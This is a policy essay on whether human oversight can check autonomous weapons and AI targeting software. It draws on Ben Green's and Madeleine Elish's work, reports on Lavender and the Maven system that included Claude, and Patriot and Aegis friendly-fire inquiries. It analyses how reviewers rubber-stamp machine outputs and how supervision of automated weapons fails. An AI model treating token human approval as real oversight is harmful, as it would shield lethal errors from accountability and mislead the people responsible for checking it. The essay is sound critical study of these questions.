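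The ICRC's main reply is that the number of mine victims has still fallen vastly since the ban. It also points out that bans on anti-personnel weapons have not stopped armies from developing similar weapons, such as anti-vehicle mines and lasers, for use against equipment. Under its proposals, an army could still use autonomous weapons against missiles, tanks, radars and warships, the targets that matter most in a war between large armies.

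The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also reduces what states would have to give up to join a treaty. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. Ukraine could presumably keep these drones under a treaty, provided that its pilots actually choose the targets.

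The ICRC's most successful examples are the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995, both adopted before the weapons reached the battlefield. Every army could comply because none had to give up a weapon it was already using. The argument from these bans is getting weaker, since Stop Killer Robots itself reports that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It applies best to weapons that target people, if the ICRC is right that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects.

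Limits on time and area would also put an army at a military disadvantage. A munition that hunts radars and stops searching after thirty minutes will miss a radar that the enemy switches on after forty, while an opponent outside the treaty could keep its own munition in the air all day. An army bound by the treaty could launch a second munition, which would cost more money but require an officer to look at the area again.

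## The view that a human overseer is a weak safeguard

Some critics agree that machines make dangerous mistakes but think a person who approves or supervises the machine will miss most of them. For example, an officer who must look at the area again before launching a second munition protects people only if she can see something that would change her mind, and these critics doubt that overseers usually can. They also think requiring human oversight does harm, because it leads everyone else to believe that somebody is checking.

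Most of the evidence for this view concerns courts, police forces and military decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons.

### How a requirement can legitimise a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that give people a role in overseeing government software, such as a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and fourteen stress that officials may overrule the software. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, the same word campaigners use to describe human control over weapons.

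Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". The freedom to overrule software helps only if people use it when the software is wrong, and in most of the research he reviews they do not. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. American judges made a different mistake. They often overruled recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Requiring reviewers to disagree with the software more often would not solve the problem, because the judges already disagreed with it often.

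None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" involvement defines it precisely. Together, they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. These criteria overlap with the conditions of authority and information that advocates of meaningful human control set for weapons. But Green cites experiments in which explanations of the software's output led people to trust it more, even when it was wrong.

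His other criticism is political. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score unless it is allowed to change some sentences. If it is, the court needed to decide whether the score was good enough, and relying on the judge's discretion let the court avoid that question.

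A defence ministry could likewise promote a targeting program as faster and more accurate than its analysts, then answer complaints about errors by saying that the analysts check everything. If the program really is more accurate, the analysts are badly placed to correct it. This objection is limited, however, because an analyst who is less accurate than the software on average may still have information the software lacks, such as the fact that an aid agency moved into a building that morning.

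### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls an operator a *moral crumple zone* when he takes the blame for the failure of a system over which he had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and, by extension, the people who designed and bought it.

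One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer its level from a tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the public story was mainly about them, even though the designers had given them misleading information and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

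Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. At one point the angle was so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall, so the warning came back each time a pilot began to lower the nose. Under the certification rules, Elish explains, an autopilot is working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can officially fail.

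She found the same pattern in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's automatic braking was disabled. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

These are a few well-known accidents, so they cannot show how often blame falls on the wrong person. Elish also writes about public perceptions, mostly American, not legal liability. She gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. When this radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had worked on it for months before the story broke. Elish does not oppose automation, and she credits it with making flying much safer.

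Suppose an analyst approves a target in twenty seconds because her unit's pace allows no more, and the target turns out to be a civilian. The log shows her name beside the approval, but probably not who set the pace or which engineer set the confidence threshold for proposing a target. A treaty that required only a named human approver would produce this kind of log. Accidents in air defence raise the same question about the responsibility of people who operate fast weapons.

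### More bans or more testing

People who distrust human oversight disagree about what to do next. Some would ban more systems because they think oversight does not work. Others would stop relying on it and judge each system by its measured performance.

Green combines the two. He would forbid some uses outright, such as police facial recognition, because greater accuracy or better supervision would not make them just. For the rest, he would require an agency to assess in writing, before it adopts the software, how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. In his view, if the software is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the software should mostly decide, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. People should decide alone when the software is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion.

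In the mixed cases, people should decide by default. The agency could adopt the software only after experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, showed that it improved people's decisions. The public or an elected body would also have to approve its use, which is hard to imagine for a secret targeting program.

Green's questions are useful for dividing up military tasks, although he was not writing about weapons. Recognising a type of submarine by its sound is mostly prediction, and a navy can count the errors. There is no set of correct answers for checking a machine's decision on whether the deaths of twenty shoppers would be excessive for destroying one ammunition truck, so that decision is not mostly prediction. On this approach, software might identify the submarine without a person confirming it, but it could not decide whether to strike the truck, even if it counted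 the shoppers accurately.

The academics Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times in September 2026, put more weight on bans. They argue that accuracy is different from lawfulness, and that only a human can justifiably decide to end a human life. They favour much the same bans and limits as the ICRC, but their reasoning also applies to the overseer, because they observe that AI already shapes how people perceive targets and risks. They doubt that testing can settle much, because data from armed conflict is scarce and rarely fits the variety of real situations.

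Supporters of testing can reply that people's judgement in war is also poor and that nobody measures it. Mary Cummings, one of the experts who addressed the GGE in 2018, expected machines to become far better than people at discriminating between targets. If she is right, a treaty should set a maximum error rate rather than require a human veto. The two sides disagree partly about whether realistic tests are possible, and partly about whether mistakes are the only thing wrong with letting a machine kill, which no test can resolve.

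### Lavender

The best-known evidence that approval can become a formality comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using software called Lavender to identify suspected militants. Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and marked about 37,000 of them, according to Fortune (2024).

The investigation claimed that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Officers did not have to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence, according to the text quoted in Longreads (2024). One source said officers spent about twenty seconds on each target, to make sure the person was male. Another, quoted by Ednews, reviewed dozens of targets a day and felt they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

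Fortune also cites a reported accuracy of about 90 per cent. If that applied to all 37,000 people, the software would have wrongly marked about 3,700. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these errors, because a civilian man would pass this check as easily as a fighter. The people marked were not necessarily attacked, so 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

The sixty reviews the officer described, at twenty seconds each, would take twenty minutes in total. In an eight-hour shift, the officer could have given each person eight minutes. Other duties may have filled the day, and the officer was describing only one stage of the process. But if the account is accurate, the number of targets does not by itself explain why the reviews were so short.

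The Israeli army denied much of this in a statement to *The Guardian*, reproduced in full in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm and military advantage for each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

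The allegations come from six unnamed intelligence officers. +972 shared their accounts with *The Guardian*, so the two outlets' reports do not corroborate each other. Six people describing their own work is still substantial evidence. The army spoke on the record, but it has an obvious interest in the matter.

The army and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender does, but their accounts of the quality of review may be compatible. The army described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Officers ordered to carry out an independent examination could still spend only twenty seconds on it unless someone enforced a higher standard. The army's statement gave no review times, rejection rates or error rates. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large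 scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

Even if the officers are right, weak review may not explain most of the harm. The investigation also reported that commanders set a permissive policy on civilian casualties. A careful analyst who spent an hour on each target might still have approved many of the same strikes under that policy. +972 later published a commentary with a similar point in its title, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*.

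### The first day of the Iran war

The United States used AI on a larger scale when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Its forces rely on the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the platform.

Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used advanced AI tools and said that commanders made the final decisions, according to Ground News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in war against Iran*. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war. But as of 5 March, the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it used the AI, as George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted.

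Fuller versions of *The Washington Post*'s report support a weaker claim about the first day than the IANS summary does. IANS summarises the *Post* as reporting that the military used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In the version carried by The News International (2026), 1,000 is the number of targets that American forces struck, and three unnamed people describe how Maven helped. In a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), two of those people said that Maven, with Claude, suggested "hundreds of targets" while planners were preparing for a possible attack, and supplied coordinates and an order of priority.

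The AI therefore made at least some of its suggestions before the war began. Forces may never have attacked some of the targets it suggested, and human analysts may have found many of the targets they did attack. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a similar total for the day, more than 1,000, and calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. It says Maven helped to strike these targets, which could mean that Maven helped plan and schedule the strikes as well as find the targets.

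The Decoder also cites a claim in *The Guardian* that the system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. This claim deserves more attention than the number of targets because, if it is true, the person approving a strike may get both the target and the legal case for attacking it from the same system. An error in the underlying intelligence could then affect both.

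On the same day, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *The New York Times*, citing American officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Critics blamed overreliance on AI. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper from the German think tank cep, calls it "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school as a target. It cites a Substack post and a *Guardian* article whose headline begins "AI got the blame", which does not suggest that AI was at fault. The claim is unproven. A reviewer ought to catch a school on a target list, but no public evidence establishes how this one came to be there, who approved the strike or what that person saw.

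### How much review a thousand targets would need

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Several people can work at once, so each may have longer than that to think about a target, and the useful figure is the total amount of work.

| Review time per target | Total work for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed at every hour of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 person-hours | Fewer than 1 |
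| 5 minutes | 83 person-hours | 3 or 4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 person-hours | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 person-hours | 83 |

At the pace reported for Lavender, one person could approve the whole day's list in less than six hours. Spending half an hour on each target would require about 21 people on duty at all times, or 63 in total across three eight-hour shifts. Over the first 38 days, American forces struck an average of 342 targets a day, and about seven reviewers on duty at all times could have spent half an hour on each.

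The American armed forces could certainly find 63 analysts, so a superficial review would have been a choice, and the number of targets does not show that one took place. The danger comes from speeding up the software without adding people. A team that spent thirty minutes on each of a hundred targets would have only three minutes for each if the software produced a thousand in the same time.

These figures leave out checks that other people made earlier. Analysts may have studied an air base for years, and lawyers may have approved it as a target long before the war, so the officer on duty only had to confirm that nothing had changed. That might take a minute for a runway but many hours for an apartment building, because people come and go, its use can change, and an old approval may be dangerously out of date. An average does not show this difference. A "target" may also be either a single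 launcher or a large complex with many buildings.

The calculation also can't show what the reviewers looked at. Thirty minutes spent reading the software's own summary may be a weaker check than five minutes with a recent image from another source. Outsiders would learn a little more from the number of proposals that reviewers rejected, but a low number could mean either that the software was good or that the reviewers were passive. To find out which, an army could secretly add known false targets to the queue during exercises and count how many its reviewers caught.

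### Replies on behalf of the overseer

Küsters and Conradie reply that the problem is how armies organise oversight, not oversight itself. Both the United States and Israel formally let people approve or veto each proposed target. Küsters and Conradie argue that incentives, time pressure and political resistance to accountability have undermined that power, and that researchers had described these problems years before the systems were used in war. They would keep meaningful human control but tie it to international commitments that other states can verify. Their account of practice inside the two armies relies on press reports and outside analysis, so it has the same gaps as the evidence about Lavender and Maven.

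Green allows that oversight could improve, but says how much is an open empirical question. He cites studies in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the software's suggestion. Workers using child-welfare software in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. He is more doubtful about training, which he says reduces automation bias without removing it. The experiments on automation bias test that claim more directly.

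His evidence may not transfer fully to armies. A judge rarely learns whether a risk score was right about a defendant she detained. A targeting analyst may get damage reports within hours, and could learn from them if her unit compared them with what she had approved. But judges are not usually under fire and can take longer to decide.

A fair assessment also needs to compare targeting with software to targeting without it. An officer in the Lavender investigation, quoted by Ednews, trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier in mourning. The officer said that everyone in the unit had lost someone in the attack of 7 October 2023, and that "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Using software may reduce the number of targets proposed out of revenge. It may also make killing easier for the people who approve targets, leading them to approve more. The public evidence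 does not show which effect was larger.

The hardest question for those who would remove the human overseer is who would be accountable for an unlawful strike. Elish thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society. Removing the analyst who approved the target could leave nobody responsible, because responsibility would not automatically pass to the general who set the pace or the company that wrote the software. Green wants institutional leaders to justify a system before anyone uses it. This at least creates a record of who decided to rely on the system, and an army could do it while keeping the analyst.

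### What rules on autonomous weapons leave out

The elements that states adopted in September 2026 cover only autonomous weapons. As reported, neither Lavender nor Maven is an autonomous weapon, because a person approved the target and another weapon carried out the strike. The law of armed conflict still applies to their use, but the elements' limits on targets, duration and area do not. A treaty built on those elements would therefore not address the problems reported in Gaza and Iran.

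A treaty that exempts weapons when an operator intervenes could encourage token oversight, because an army could add an "approve" button and an operator who always presses it. Green's criticism of rules on "solely" automated decisions applies here. The British data protection regulator has tried to close this gap in civilian law by treating a decision as automated even if a person has rubber-stamped it. States could read the definition of autonomous weapons in the same way, and ask whether the operator had the time, information and authority to refuse. They would then have to investigate how an army works in practice, which is much harder than inspecting a weapon.

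A duty to review targets, like the one diplomats reportedly deleted from the September text, would not be enough. If it required only that a human review each target, a twenty-second look would satisfy it.

A Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows how the distinction between the two kinds of system can be misleading. Schwarz and Dorsey cite a report in *The New York Times* that someone programmed the drone to fly to the station, and its AI then chose the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks. Three civilians died. The AI made the last choice, but the people who sent the drone had to decide whether the station was a lawful target.

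There are good reasons not to put every decision-support system into the same treaty. The term covers software that ranks reports or plans routes as well as software that proposes people to kill, and governments that resist rules on weapons would resist rules on intelligence work even more. In addition, the expert group's mandate concerns autonomous weapons. It seems more realistic that states could agree on a narrower addition, under which whoever approves a target proposed by software must see some evidence that did not come from that software, may refuse without justifying it to a superior who wants a higher count, and must record how long the review took. These requirements would apply both to an analyst with a list of names and to an operator with a veto over an autonomous weapon.

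## Can people supervise fast weapons? The record of air defence

Since the 1980s, soldiers and sailors have supervised weapons that can fire on their own. These weapons shoot down missiles and aircraft, and their crews may have a minute or less to stop them from firing. *Meaning-less human control* (Drone Wars UK, 2021) cites a SIPRI estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems. A person is still in charge of these systems, but computers do a growing share of the work. When one of them destroys the wrong aircraft, the government concerned sometimes publishes what the crew saw and did. The fullest accounts concern the US Army's Patriot, which fires from land, and the US Navy's Aegis, which directs missiles from warships.

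### How Patriot crews came to rely on the automatic mode

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His paper *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode the operator is in the loop, while in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and can only veto an engagement.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and the radar picture is more ambiguous. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

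That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles during the first Gulf War. A person could not work through each step of an engagement fast enough to hit a Scud, so crews switched to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and Hawley thinks the apparent success made the army complacent. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

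### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what happened next.

The battery's radar tracked the jet, and a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. Such missiles home in on radars, so the crew had reason to believe they were the target. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew then launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

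The computer had misclassified the jet because its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad. They covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to fire, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The jet did not answer the challenge because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, and the airmen did not know about this one.

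According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They used some of it for a sensible check, which gave a misleading result. Other checks were unavailable or difficult. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They also had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The inquiry thought such a link would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

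The crew could also have waited, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if a real anti-radiation missile had been approaching, waiting could have killed them. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on false alarms.

They may not have had a full minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an army report on the system's human factors, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. Hawley gives the figure in passing, and the two sources may count from different moments. Ten seconds would leave time for little more than a look at the symbol, and not for the call to the neighbouring battery that a minute would allow.

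American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed eight contributory factors, nearly all of which were in place before the Tornado appeared on the screen. They included the rules themselves, the classification criteria, the missing codes, the battery's isolation, the jet's faulty IFF and a return route that did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

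### The F/A-18

After this accident, commanders wanted an additional human check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit detected what looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

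The interceptor, which carries its own seeker for the last part of its flight, searched for a ballistic missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18. According to The Register (2004), the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* and died instantly.

The commanders' precaution failed because it depended on the director understanding what the machine would do with his order. A Patriot operator can also abort a missile in flight, but the crews did not do so. An army board found that the director had enough evidence to abort, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the army had taught them.

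The air force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky Iraq had no more missiles for Patriot to stop.

### How bad was Patriot's record?

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compares the friendly aircraft lost with the number of sorties. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, so Patriot destroyed roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

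The second figure helps explain why crews trusted the system, since almost every friendly aircraft passed safely. But an operator looking at a hostile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong. The first figure is closer to that, but it leaves out false alarms that crews recognised and ignored. If there were many of these, the system was less reliable than the 18 per cent suggests, and the crews were better at catching its errors than it suggests.

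The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but criticised its treatment of friendly aircraft. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems did not share enough information. Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks better than conditions in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The board recommended more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and new software, displays and training.

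People without much automation made a similar mistake in the same war. The crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because they believed it was an enemy missile site.

### Why monitoring is hard

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of work and that better operators would not solve the problem.

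An operator's attention fades when nothing happens for hours. If he has only been watching, he also needs more time to work out what is going on before he can intervene than someone who has been running the engagement. Over months, he loses the skill of running one by hand. A long period without errors makes all of this worse, because it gives him good reason to stop checking.

The army's practices added to these difficulties. It assigned inexperienced people to key positions and moved them on before they became proficient. Its board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Operational tests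 had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses.

Hawley had warned the army about most of this in a 1992 paper on automation in air defence. A senior technical specialist on the army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Because Hawley is defending his own forecast, his account calls for some caution, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

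After the accidents, the army changed its courses to include similar incidents and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. It also tested a larger control centre modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis ships, accepting that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. In the 2006 test, simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The test was not a fair trial of the new centre, however, because the unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard. In 2017 Hawley reported that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

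The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley also wanted this, along with long, hands-on training with difficult cases, but he expected less from it than the board did. He wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and that reliable supervision of a complex system may be "an unreasonable performance expectation". He still supports automatic modes for defence against large missile attacks, in which people who intervene too much could be overwhelmed.

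Hawley's account is also relevant to how a treaty is worded. American air-defence systems have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how engineers designed the systems or how crews used them, and developers considered it met as long as "a warm body" was at the controls.

### The *Vincennes*

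In both Patriot accidents the machine was wrong and people went along with it. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites analysis that found the ship's Aegis system had worked correctly. The system had identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as an attacker might. The ship fired in what its officers believed was self-defence.

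The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier. The crew were expecting an attack and probably interpreted the new contact as one. More time might have helped them, but they already had the information that should have stopped them from firing.

This case seriously challenges the view that a human decision is a safeguard in itself, since the airliner would presumably have survived if the crew had accepted the system's identification. That doesn't mean Aegis should have had the final say, because a machine that is right about one aircraft may be wrong about the next. The Georgetown study's brief account also doesn't establish how clearly the ship's displays showed the aircraft's altitude and identity. If the correct reading was hard to find during the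 battle, the error was a design problem as well as a human one.

The *Vincennes* case also shows that telling operators to trust machines less isn't enough, since that advice might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved Flight 655.

### The *Gettysburg*

The navy's most recent published case dates from 22 December 2024, during fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen. The cruiser *Gettysburg*, which also has Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* as the jet came in to land. Both crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected in time. About a minute later another F/A-18 approached the carrier, and a second missile missed it by one or two plane lengths.

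On the cruiser, the crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The Houthis had just fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships, sooner than the crew expected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the navy's investigation at length, and several of the faults resemble those of 2003:

- The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the people on watch did not know that it was not working.
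- Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
- The ship had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagement.
- The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.
- The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had missed the planning for that day's strike on Yemen.

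Some people realised what was happening and called for the cruiser to cease fire, but its crew ignored them or did not hear them. The navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw the danger too late for it to help.

The captain decided to fire. The investigation concluded that by then he had little grasp of the situation and that his control-room team could not help him regain it. This is worrying for the Patriot reforms, because the army had modelled them on the Aegis control room. A larger team helps only if its members have different information or are willing to tell the captain he is wrong. On the *Gettysburg*, most of the team's sources of information had failed, and the navy found a lack of "forceful backup".

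Investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and that it was neither responsible nor prudent. They said he could have understood and reduced the problems with equipment and training, but also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The navy replaced him a little over a month later.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to problems with training, backup and cohesion and does not mention the faulty IFF or data link. People who read only the summary could easily conclude that the failure was purely human, which is how an operator becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But an officer told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the navy has spent more than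 $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

### Two services, similar machines

The Georgetown study compares Patriot and Aegis because the two systems can do much the same things, but the army and navy organised their crews differently.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Most automatic setting | Fires at targets that meet set criteria unless a person halts it | The same |
| Automatic identification | A single mode | Separate functions that a crew can switch on individually or together |
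| Official preference | Automatic engagement by default, in guidance from 2002 | Decisions by people, who can identify targets manually even when automatic functions are running |
| People involved | Two in the battery's control van, with a battalion headquarters above them | Several qualified officers and sailors on the same ship |
| Training | Drills, and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment such as IFF may malfunction |

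Kahn and colleagues conclude that the army built a bias towards the machine into its organisation, and the navy a bias towards people. These biases may matter more than the mode the weapon is set to. They report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the computer's wrong identification. The operator was formally in the loop but added very little to the computer's decision.

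The contrast may not be as sharp as the study suggests. Its evidence for the navy's scepticism includes a training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes*, so the manual cannot show how the navy had trained that crew. The same manual told sailors that if time was short and no correct IFF response came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew made much the same assumption about the Tornado. Sailors trained this way could act on their doubts about IFF only when they had time.

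These cases do not show which approach is safer, because the two services had different missions and surroundings, and a handful of accidents over 36 years is too few to compare rates. According to the study, neither approach removes the risk. The comparison does show that a government can change how much an operator contributes without changing the weapon, by altering the default mode, the size of the team or the training.

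### Has practice lowered the standard?

In a study that Drone Wars UK helped to publish, the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems used around the world and analysed well-known failures, including the loss of Flight 655. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, an article introducing the study, Bode (2021) writes that decades of developing, testing and using such systems have "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control in specific situations. She and Watts think this sets a bad precedent for autonomous weapons.

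Patriot's history fits the claim well. Engineers added functions to cope with faster missiles, the functions seemed to work in a war, and letting the computer choose what to shoot went from the exception to the default. Nobody had decided in 1984 that this should be normal practice. Hawley describes the same gradual change, and says the operator's job shifted from controlling the weapon to supervising it while training stayed much the same.

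The trend is less clear across air defence as a whole. After the 2003 accidents, the air force stopped Patriot units from firing freely, and the restrictions were still largely in place in 2017. Formally, this increased human control. A catalogue of what systems can do doesn't show how crews use them, and well-known failures are by definition cases in which control broke down. To show that control has declined, researchers would need to know how often crews with older, manual systems shot at the wrong aircraft.

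The point about precedent is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a decline. A government can cite its long use of air-defence systems as evidence that the same kind of control is sufficient for newer weapons. The accidents are a reason to reject that argument if it rests on long use alone. The Patriot operators of 2003 and the captain of the *Gettysburg* could all have held their fire, so a rule requiring only that a human be able to refuse or abort would have been met each time.

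### The engagements nobody counts

Investigators write reports when a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, but usually not when an operator suspects that a hostile symbol is a mistake and waits until the computer corrects it. More than thirty American warships took part in the recent fighting around the Red Sea, and the public does not know how often their crews held fire on a friendly aircraft that the system had flagged as hostile. The accidents therefore show that supervision can fail, and much about how it fails, but not how often it works.

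They also leave out what would have happened without supervision. Patriot on its own would still have classified the Tornado as a missile, and it might have fired on other aircraft that crews had let pass. Removing operators because they missed two errors could be a mistake if they had caught twenty others. Armed forces could find out how many errors operators catch by logging every engagement an operator refuses or cancels and later checking whether the decision was right.

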